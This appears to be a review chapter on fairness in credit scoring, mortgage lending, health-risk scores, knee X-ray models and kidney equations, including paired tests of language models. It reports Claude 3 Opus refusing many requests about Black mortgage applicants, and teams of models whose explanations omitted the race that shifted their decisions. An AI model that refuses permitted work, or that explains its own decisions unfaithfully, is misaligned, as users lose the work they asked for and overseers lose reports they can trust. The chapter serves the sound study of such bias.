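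Noise can produce both results at once. Blattner and Nelson used simulations to show that a noisy score with no built-in bias will be miscalibrated if the groups' true risks differ. Suppose two people both score 650, but one belongs to a group that averages 620 and the other to a group that averages 720. If their formula gives equal weight to the score and the group average, the best estimates of their creditworthiness are 635 and 685, so the first person is more likely to default. Yet reliable borrowers in the lower-average group also tend to score lower than reliable borrowers in the other group, because the score cannot fully distinguish them from riskier members of their own group.

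Bakker and his co-authors conclude that missed payments, more than the scoring formula, keep Black Americans' scores low. By age 30, 73% of Black people had been at least 90 days late on an account in the previous four years, compared with 36% of white people. The type and age of people's first accounts explained very little of the Black–white score gap, and late payments explained a further 65%. Thin files therefore do not seem to be the main reason for low scores, although they can make scores less accurate. Income and wealth accounted for at most about a third of the differences in repayment.

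### Returns on an online lender's personal loans

Coots and colleagues used a profit-based audit to trace how calibration errors affected loan prices at an online US lender that approved and priced loans entirely by software. They had the monthly repayments on 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019 and every variable that the lender's risk model used.

The internal rate of return, the annual rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the money lent, was calculated from each group's pooled payments. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, and loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men had therefore received cheaper loans relative to the risk they posed, though they did not necessarily pay lower interest rates than other people.

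The lender's own targets rule out the possibility that it accepted lower returns from Black borrowers and from men because it considered them safer. It aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its average targets for these two groups were among the highest. Both groups also left a larger share of what they had borrowed unpaid. Coots and her co-authors then tested whether these borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. They estimated the returns the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and found the same gaps.

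A more likely explanation is that the lender's model estimated risk inaccurately. The lender would not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained a group-blind model on the same variables. It was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. The lender's actual prices were consistent with these errors. Among borrowers charged the same annual percentage rate (APR), Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

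The researchers then added estimated race and sex to their model. Its AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, but its predictions now matched the actual default rates in every group. They also simulated a lender using the group-aware model to approve and price loans.

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | +1 point | Little change |
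| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

Correcting the calibration error would help women but make loans harder to get and more expensive for Black applicants. Someone who cares mainly about access to credit might prefer to correct the model for sex but not for race. US law forbids the group-aware model, so Coots and her co-authors present it only as an illustration.

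The auditors could not establish why the group-blind model was wrong. One possibility is that borrowers with the same income and credit history differ in how much help they can get from family when money runs short, which no application form records. The audit covers only one lender and relies on estimated race and sex. Most of the repayments fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when defaults may have followed an unusual pattern. But the finding on race agrees with Bakker and colleagues' much larger study, in which the researchers knew people's race.

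### One mortgage market under several definitions

In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) applied six definitions of fairness to the same market. They used about 212 million mortgage applications from 2004 to 2023 and matched some of the approved ones to repayment records for 39 million loans. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind within two years.

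Two of their tests require data on borrowers who only just qualified, or on refused applicants whose later repayment is known. The researchers found both kinds of people by looking for those who had applied to more than one lender. The records contain no names, so a program grouped applications that were almost identical. The researchers estimate that more than 92% of these groups each represent one person. If one lender refused an applicant and another approved them, that person was close to the cut-off, and the loan record shows whether they repaid.

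| What the researchers compared | Result for Black and white applicants |
|---|---|
| Refusal rates (demographic parity) | Lenders refused Black applicants more often |
| Default rates among approved borrowers | 8.3% for Black borrowers, 2.3% for white borrowers |
| Default rates among people whom one lender approved and another refused | Higher for Black borrowers, which suggests a slightly looser standard |
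| Among people who repaid, the share whom every lender approved (equal opportunity) | 6 points lower for Black applicants |
| Among people who defaulted, the share whom every lender approved | About 15% in both groups |
| Refusal rates after allowing for income, credit score and other factors | Still higher for Black applicants, but the size of the gap varied more than sixfold with the method |
| Share of approved loans, compared with share of the lowest-risk applicants | Black applicants slightly over-represented |

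Because of inframarginality, the 6-point gap among people who repaid does not by itself prove that the lenders discriminated. Black borrowers near the cut-off defaulted more often, so a lender could argue that it cannot have held them to a stricter standard.

Elzayn and colleagues show that a lender who judged every applicant by true default risk alone would pass the test of borrowers near the cut-off, but the real market failed it. Lenders may be using models that understate Black applicants' risk, as in the audit of personal loans. Elzayn and colleagues' own default model, trained without race, made the same error. Public programmes that encourage lending to minority borrowers could also explain the result. Blattner and Nelson used the timing of bank inspections to study borrowers near the cut-off and found a much smaller difference, with default rates of 6.9% for minority borrowers and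 6.3% for others.

The tests that rely on repeat applications leave out anyone who gave up after one refusal, and those people may differ from applicants who kept trying. None of the six definitions covers loan prices or people whom a lender discouraged from applying.

The definitions sometimes agree. Among the 40 states with enough data, Missouri did worse than ten other states on all six measures compared.

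## Language models in triage and mortgage underwriting

The diagnostic and credit models in the previous sections each learned one task from labelled examples, while large language models can perform many tasks. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then tune them to follow instructions. Hospitals and lenders can give such a model a written case and ask for a decision without training it on their own patients or borrowers. The model's training text also includes what people have written about race, sex and poverty, so a description of the patient or applicant may affect its answer.

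### How a paired test works

In a paired test, researchers give a model the same case twice and change only the stated group. For example, "a 50-year-old white man with chest pain" becomes "a 50-year-old Black man with chest pain". If the answers differ systematically, the changed word is the cause. Comparing error rates between real groups of patients cannot isolate the cause, because the groups may also differ in age or in how ill they are.

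Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same text can produce different answers on two attempts. Random changes should favour each group about equally often. Suppose a model gives both versions the same priority in 920 of 1,000 cases, treats the Black version as more urgent in 60 and treats the white version as more urgent in 20. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired data, uses only the 80 cases in which the answers differ:

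(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 20 is strong evidence that the word has an effect. The effect is modest, a net shift of 40 cases in 1,000.

If a model rates one version of a case in a paired test as urgent and the other as able to wait, at least one rating is wrong, but finding out which requires comparing them with a doctor's judgement or the patient's outcome. A model could also treat both versions identically and still miss more disease in one group, for example because it is worse at recognizing that group's typical symptoms.

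The test also covers only the cue that the researchers changed. A model that does not respond to the word "Black" may still respond to proxies for race, such as names and addresses. Changing these proxies is a less precise test of race because they may also suggest income.

### Emergency patients with different descriptions

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had a control version with no social description and 23 versions that gave the patient's race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation. The models rated the urgency of each version and recommended which tests and treatment to give and whether to order a mental health assessment.

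The largest differences were in mental health. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment for unhoused patients than for the control version. Differences in urgency were much smaller and were significant in only two of the nine models. Llama-3.1-70B's urgency score, for instance, was 2.7% higher for Black and Native American patients.

A larger version of the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, used 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds to generate more than 1.7 million answers, and compared the models with a baseline derived from doctors' judgements. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments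 six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. Patients described as having high incomes got more recommendations for CT and MRI scans.

The direction of these differences depends on the medical problem. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 invented cases. The models recommended mental health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for unhoused patients and 12.2 points less often for Black transgender women. They recommended brain scans 4 points more often for patients with low incomes. The differences were smaller when the case contained clearer diagnostic information, which suggests that models rely more on social descriptions when the medical facts are unclear.

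Some tests found that women received less care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites a study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which identical cases got a lower severity score about 2.1% more often when the text described a woman. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested women had less need for pain medication.

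A test with reference answers can measure errors as well as differences between groups. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had three doctors set the correct urgency for 60 cases, then varied the patient's race and sex along with other details. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer such errors for Black patients to 14 points more. The test did detect an effect when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, which raised the share of changed recommendations in borderline cases from 3% to 13%.

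### Teams of models

Some developers combine several copies of a model into a team that exchanges answers before reaching a decision, in the hope that the copies will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether such teams also remove differences by race. They used 120 real emergency cases from a US hospital database and five models: Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama. Each team worked in three stages:

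1. Five copies of the same model separately rated the case on a standard triage scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.
2. In two further rounds, each copy saw some of the others' answers and could revise its own.
3. A final call to the model, in the role of the senior doctor, read the five answers and made the team's decision.

The researchers tried four structures for the second stage. In one, every copy saw all the others' answers, while in another, the copies formed a chain and each saw only the previous copy's answer. The researchers ran each combination of five models and four structures three times, for a total of 60 runs.

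In 57 of the 60 runs, the average decision was more urgent for the Black versions of the cases than for the white versions. In the other three, the averages were equal. The average gap for each combination of model and structure was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 is the same as moving 6 of the 120 patients up one level.

Across about 7,200 pairs of decisions, the teams rated the Black version of the case more urgent in 438 pairs and the white version more urgent in 121, and gave both versions the same level in the rest. The difference was in the same direction for all five models. However, all 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so the runs are not independent, and a few unusual cases could account for much of the pattern.

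Working in a team did not reliably shrink the gap. For every model, at least one team structure produced a gap at least as large as the one in the copies' first, separate answers, but which structure did so varied by model. In one case, three of the five copies first rated the Black version one level more urgent than the white version. After seeing the others' answers, the remaining two changed theirs to match, so the difference between the two versions grew.

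Wang and colleagues reran part of the experiment and asked the models to explain their decisions. The decisions for the Black and white versions differed in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations mentioned race, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

### Whether more urgent triage is a harm

A Black patient may benefit when a model moves them up the queue. The models in this experiment tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so a shift toward urgency brought some ratings closer to the hospital's. Four of the five models made slightly smaller errors on the versions with Black patients. Underestimating a patient's urgency is also usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

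Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the shift a harm. Emergency departments have limited staff and beds, so moving one patient forward makes others wait, and patients treated as sicker than they are may undergo unnecessary tests and admissions. All five models also rated urgency above the hospital's own level more often for the Black version than for the white version, so the shift did not only correct ratings that were too low.

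The experiment did not measure what happens to patients, so the amount of harm is unknown. If hospitals currently underestimate how ill Black patients are, some of the extra urgency could be useful, but a model that adds it because of the word "Black" cannot identify the patients who need it. The extra mental health assessments are more likely to be harmful, because the models recommended them far more often than was clinically indicated, and a doctor may then overlook a physical cause of the patient's symptoms.

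### Mortgage applications

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early paired test in lending, first reported in 2024. The researchers took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining two stated races with three credit scores. They chose mortgage approval as a test because the law regulates it strictly, although they did not expect lenders to use general-purpose models to approve mortgages directly.

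GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A 61-point increase in credit score raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so being Black reduced approvals about as much as having a credit score 120 points lower (8.5 / 4.3 × 61). Both gaps were larger for applicants with low credit scores.

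In April 2024, the team tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants, but the gap in approval rates varied. Meta's two Llama 3 models had almost no gap because they approved almost everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, and its refusals often cited the mention of race as a problem.

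Less direct cues about race had smaller effects. When Bowen and colleagues removed the stated race and added names that most Americans perceive as Black or white, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was 1.3 percentage points and its interest-rate gap was 0.10 points. When they compared the cities with the largest and smallest Black populations in each state, the interest-rate gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not significant.

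The researchers argue that the higher rates did not reflect risk, because Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of 1,000 approved loans fell behind on payments about equally often. But a sample that small could easily miss a difference, and Elzayn and colleagues found a large one in their much bigger set of mortgage records.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small open models respond to the racial make-up of an applicant's neighbourhood. It used 8,373 real applications from mostly Black, mostly Hispanic or heavily Asian neighbourhoods in five states. Each model received every application twice, once with the real neighbourhood's minority share and relative income, and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two neighbourhoods' relative incomes were similar but not identical.

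Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often in most combinations of state and group. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with the real neighbourhood and 34.0% with the white one. Mistral-7B refused both versions at almost the same rate.

The models also had to choose reasons for each refusal from the nine that US lenders report. Mistral refused some New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods both with the real neighbourhood and with a white one substituted. It gave "other" as a reason for 51% of these applications with the real neighbourhood and 8% with the white one. Applicants cannot tell from "other" what to fix or dispute. A version of Llama tuned for finance cited credit history more often when the neighbourhood was mostly Black or Hispanic,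 although the applications contained no information about credit history.

These gaps may be smaller at a real lender. The prompts left out credit scores and savings, so the neighbourhood may have mattered more than it would in a full application. Lenders had also refused every application in the sample, so the results may not apply to stronger applicants. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use.

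### Telling a model to ignore the group

The simplest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. Bowen and colleagues added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared, and its interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws worked less well, reducing the approval gap by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%. The researchers tested these instructions on only one of their eight models.

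Instructions have worked less reliably on other models. Agarwal and colleagues told their models to ignore the neighbourhood or to act as an examiner checking compliance with fair-lending law. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
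| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

No instruction reduced the gap in every model. A more general request to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. With the same request, applicants from minority neighbourhoods got "other" as a reason significantly more often in 35 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group, up from 20. The instructions may have had less effect because the researchers did not use the prompt format each model was trained on.

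Instructions were also unreliable in medicine. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases in the 2025 emergency study. In the experiment with teams, telling the model to ignore race at the final stage changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a triage level and did not consistently narrow it. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the average gap in all five models, and in Phi-4 the gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078.

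### Removing identifiers and checking the whole system

Removing race from the case works only if it is done early enough. When Wang and colleagues hid the patient's race from the final stage alone, the gap barely changed, because the five answers the model combined at that stage already reflected race. When they removed race from the text given to every copy of the model, the two versions of the case became identical and the gap disappeared, with little change in accuracy.

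Removing stated race also reduced the disparity in lending, at least when little else in the application revealed race. GPT-4 Turbo suggested substantially higher interest rates for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with the same credit risk when race was stated, and similar rates when it was omitted. But the tests with names and cities show that proxies can still produce a gap, as they can in ordinary credit and diagnostic models.

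Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, has not reliably removed bias either. The Llama model tuned for finance had an average refusal gap of 8.8 points, compared with 12.0 for the general model it came from, but it more often gave insufficient cash as a reason for refusing applicants from minority neighbourhoods. Its developers tuned it for financial tasks, not for equal treatment, so this result is weak evidence of what training aimed at reducing bias could achieve.

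Wang and colleagues also gave each of the five copies a different version of the same patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no stated race. When every copy received all the others' answers, the gap between the copies given the Black and white versions fell by 67% to 94%. When the copies worked in a chain, the gap grew in three of the five models. This method is more complicated than deleting race from the text, and the experiment did not show that it was more accurate.

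The researchers recommend testing the whole system, because a team's behaviour did not follow predictably from its members' answers. An auditor would run the system once for each version of a case and compare the final decisions. The mortgage results suggest comparing the stated reasons too, since Mistral refused applicants at nearly equal rates but explained those refusals differently.

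## Changing what the model is trained to predict

Developers can correct label bias by changing only the label and keeping the same people, inputs and training procedure. The best-documented example is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

### A measure of need based on spending

Care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to score patients and find those who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used scores. The paper does not name the score's developer, but the AI Incident Database's *Optum* page lists the developer as the health services company Optum.

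The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medicines and costs, but it did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

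At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients were also more severely ill at any given score, with higher blood pressure and worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. Earlier research links a difference in long-term blood sugar as large as the one in this study to a 30% difference in death rates.

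### Why accurate cost predictions understated illness

The score was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it was well calibrated for that purpose. Black patients with the median score had average costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients with the same score. An auditor who compared the score only with costs would have found little wrong.

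Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and his co-authors suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work even when they have insurance. Black patients may also trust doctors less, and doctors may treat them differently.

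A score can predict costs accurately but misjudge how sick patients are. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients.

1. A white patient with four conditions costs 4 × $2,000 = $8,000, and a Black patient with five conditions costs 5 × $1,600 = $8,000.
2. A model that predicts costs perfectly gives these two patients the same score, although the Black patient has one more condition.
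3. If the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, a white patient with four conditions gets in. A Black patient with the same four conditions has a predicted cost of $6,400 and does not.

Write C for next year's cost, H for the number of chronic conditions, R for the score and E for an average. The score satisfied the equation on the first line, at least roughly, but the inequality on the second line was also true:

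E(C | R, Black) = E(C | R, white)

E(H | R, Black) > E(H | R, white)

As with any label bias, neither a more accurate cost model nor more training records with the same label would have helped.

### What a different label would change

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation that did not involve retraining a model. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. The swaps relied on how many conditions each patient turned out to have, which isn't known when a model makes its prediction. The 46.5% shows how large the disparity was, but training on a new label would probably raise the Black share by less.

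The researchers also trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

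| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new top group accounted for less of the total spending than the group chosen by predicted cost, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending. Care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, so a hospital that made this change would lose little of the savings it hoped for.

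Doctors' judgement corrected much less of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band, keeping each band's enrolment rate the same, and 26.9% if it had enrolled the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions.

### The manufacturer's test and what followed

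Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the model's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then retrained the model to predict an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

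The 84% figure refers to the extra illness Black patients had at a given score, so it cannot be converted into a share of programme places or compared directly with the rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. Some of the remaining excess illness may come from the cost component of the new label.

This test took place on the manufacturer's records, not in hospitals using a revised score. In 2019 the researchers called the new label a first step and said they hoped to include improvements in a future version of the product. Their paper does not show whether that happened or how many health systems changed the score they used. The problem went beyond one company, since predicting cost was standard across the industry. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to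 comment on the findings.

Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the study in a June 2026 podcast, KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?*. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment, while federal requirements are narrowing. Runquist offers them sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing products before purchase. A buyer could use such an audit to ask which outcome a score predicts, without needing access to the vendor's code.

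### Learning from patients' pain

In 2021, Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors applied the same idea to knee X-rays. Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears away the joints, report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays show equally severe damage. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the usual way of reading X-rays misses. Radiologists generally use a five-level scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which researchers developed decades ago in white British patients. A model trained to reproduce those grades would also miss any damage they don't capture.

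Pierson and her colleagues instead trained a neural network mainly to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. Predicting the radiologists' grades and other visible features was a secondary task, meant to help the network learn what matters medically in an image. They trained and tuned it on data from 2,877 US patients and tested it on 1,295 others. They then fitted an equation of this form:

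pain = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + c × severity

Here b is the average difference in pain between Black patients and others with equally severe damage. The researchers estimated b twice, measuring severity once by the radiologists' grade and once by the network's prediction.

| Measure of severity held constant | Racial gap in pain, on a 100-point scale | Share of the gap explained |
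|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also explained 32% of the gap in pain between lower-income and other patients, compared with 16% for the radiologists' grade. Some of the pain that doctors might attribute to patients' circumstances therefore seems to have a physical cause in the knee.

Two results suggest that the network did more than recognise Black patients and predict more pain for them, which was a possible explanation because Jones and Glocker showed that chest X-rays can reveal race. First, the network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did even within racial groups. Second, when the researchers retrained it without any Black patients, so that it could not learn that Black patients report more pain, it still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the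 grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained about 4.9 times as much as the grade.

The new label could affect who gets a knee replacement. The researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible if the patient had severe pain and the X-ray showed severe damage. Judging damage by the network's prediction instead of the radiologists' grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether these additional patients would benefit from surgery. They also could not say which features of the knee the network was using. Its predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade.

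### When a better label is missing or also biased

Pierson and her colleagues could train their model on patients' reports of pain only because an earlier study had asked thousands of patients about it. Hospitals seldom have such reports alongside their X-rays. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that someone could measure but has not, such as a detailed assessment of a patient's health needs. A hospital can pay to collect such assessments, at least for a sample of patients.

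Counting chronic conditions avoids the bias in spending but depends on doctors having diagnosed them. Ceccon and colleagues note that poor care and barriers to access also cause underdiagnosis in medical data. A model trained on recorded conditions may therefore underestimate the needs of patients who rarely see a doctor. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than white patients (4.3 against 4.9) but more recorded conditions (1.9 against 1.2). The count picked up much of the difference in illness but may still have understated it. Laboratory results such as blood sugar depend less on a doctor's judgement, though someone still has to order the test.

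Lenders also choose among labels. A model trained to predict missed mortgage payments may rank applicants differently from one trained to predict any overdue bill, even a phone bill. The second label gives a lender more examples of people in difficulty, but it is less closely related to the loan.

### Need, benefit and the effects of past care

Even a perfect measure of illness may not identify the patients whom a programme would help most, although health systems generally assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from care management. Suppose one patient would spend 10 days in hospital next year without the programme and 9 with it, while another would spend 6 without it and 2 with it. A score based on need would rank the first patient higher, although the programme would prevent one hospital day for that patient and four for the other.

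Estimating benefit requires knowing what would happen to similar patients with and without the programme, ideally from a randomised trial. Without this information, researchers have to construct a substitute. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), which uses the Obermeyer dataset to test ways of allocating care, builds its "ground-truth benefit" from the number of chronic conditions and avoidable medical expenses, so its results depend on how well those two quantities approximate benefit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which illness and cost are separate components of the outcome. Keeping them separate postpones the decision about how much each should count, which researchers must make before training if they combine the two in an index.

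Past treatment can also distort a label. Suppose patients with a certain medical history would cost $20,000 a year without care management and $12,000 with it, and half of them were in the programme when the hospital collected its data. Their average recorded cost is $16,000. A model trained on these records will underestimate their costs without the programme, and may exclude patients the programme would help. One remedy is to train only on patients who were not enrolled. This works if enrolled and unenrolled patients with the same recorded details would have had similar costs without the programme. Reject inference in lending relies on a similar assumption.

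Developers increasingly ask language models to write this kind of code. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several tasks. One task used a modified version of the synthetic patient data that Obermeyer's team had released, and the goal was to predict what patients' costs would be without care management. When the prompt gave no guidance about the effects of past care, none of 180 responses from six models tested in August 2026 handled those effects correctly, and only 3 of 150 responses from five newer models did. Another 60 of the newer models' responses mentioned the problem but did not correct it in the code.

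Plainly describing how the programme affects costs and how the hospital would use the predictions raised the success rate to 57% for older models and 99% for newer ones. Only about 0.9% of patient records involved someone in the programme, so ignoring its effects would probably change few predictions in this dataset. The error would matter more where treatment is common. Zhang and Coston used cost as the outcome throughout, so their results do not show whether the models would have flagged problems with using cost to measure need.

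People may not notice a poor choice of label either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a statistical check for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The developer lists one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the model should not be predicting, such as race or a different disease. After recalibrating the scores for each outcome, the test compares the average prediction errors. The model passes only if there is strong evidence that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the forbidden one:

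average error for the forbidden outcome > average error for each acceptable outcome

In an example based on admissions, the model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but failed when it was race. A failure is inconclusive because the data may be too limited to show a real difference. Coston still argues that after a failure, developers should re-examine their choice of target before they try to adjust the model's error rates.

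Coston did not apply the test to health costs. A hospital could do so by treating high spending as the forbidden outcome and several serious illnesses as acceptable ones, but it would still need reliable records of those illnesses.

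## Removing or adding race and sex as inputs

After choosing what a model should predict, developers must decide whether it may use a person's race or sex to predict it. US law forbids lenders to use either, but hospitals have used both for decades, often in simple formulas that predate machine learning. Many hospitals are now dropping race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that the change has spread to more hospitals and branches of medicine in recent years. Whether patients benefit depends on how accurate the old formula was and what doctors use the result for.

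### Race in the kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly takes hours, so doctors usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Weak kidneys leave more creatinine in the blood, but muscular people also produce more of it. The equations for estimated GFR (eGFR) therefore include age and sex. At the same creatinine level, a woman gets a lower eGFR than a man of the same age, because women have less muscle on average.

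For about two decades, the standard equations also included race:

eGFR for a Black patient = eGFR for any other patient with the same results × k

The multiplier k was 1.210 in one widely used equation and 1.159 in another, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. The researchers who introduced the multiplier had found higher creatinine levels in Black participants and attributed them to greater muscle mass. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call that explanation a misconception unsupported by evidence.

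In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they start dialysis. If creatinine, age and sex give an eGFR of 18, a white patient qualifies, but a Black patient's reported value is 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, or 21.8 with the larger multiplier, and both values are too high to qualify. The Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted value falls to 17.3 or 16.5, respectively. If it falls by 2 points a year, the multiplier delays the start of waiting time by about 1.4 or 1.7 years.

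In 2021, a task force of US kidney organisations recommended a new equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, has banned race-based estimates for transplant purposes since 27 July 2022.

### Accuracy near the transplant limit

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) checked the old estimates against direct measurements in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*. The 470 measurements, from 311 Black adults with kidney disease, tracked how quickly the kidneys cleared an injected chemical. The researchers calculated eGFR with and without the 1.159 multiplier. In the table, a plus sign means the estimate made the kidneys look healthier than they were.

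| Measured GFR | Average error with the multiplier | Average error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| 20 to 25 | +5.1 | +1.3 |
| 25 to 30 | +2.8 | −1.4 |
| 30 to 35 | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| 35 to 40 | +3.7 | −1.9 |
| 40 to 45 | −0.1 | −5.9 |
| All measurements | +3.1 | −1.7 |

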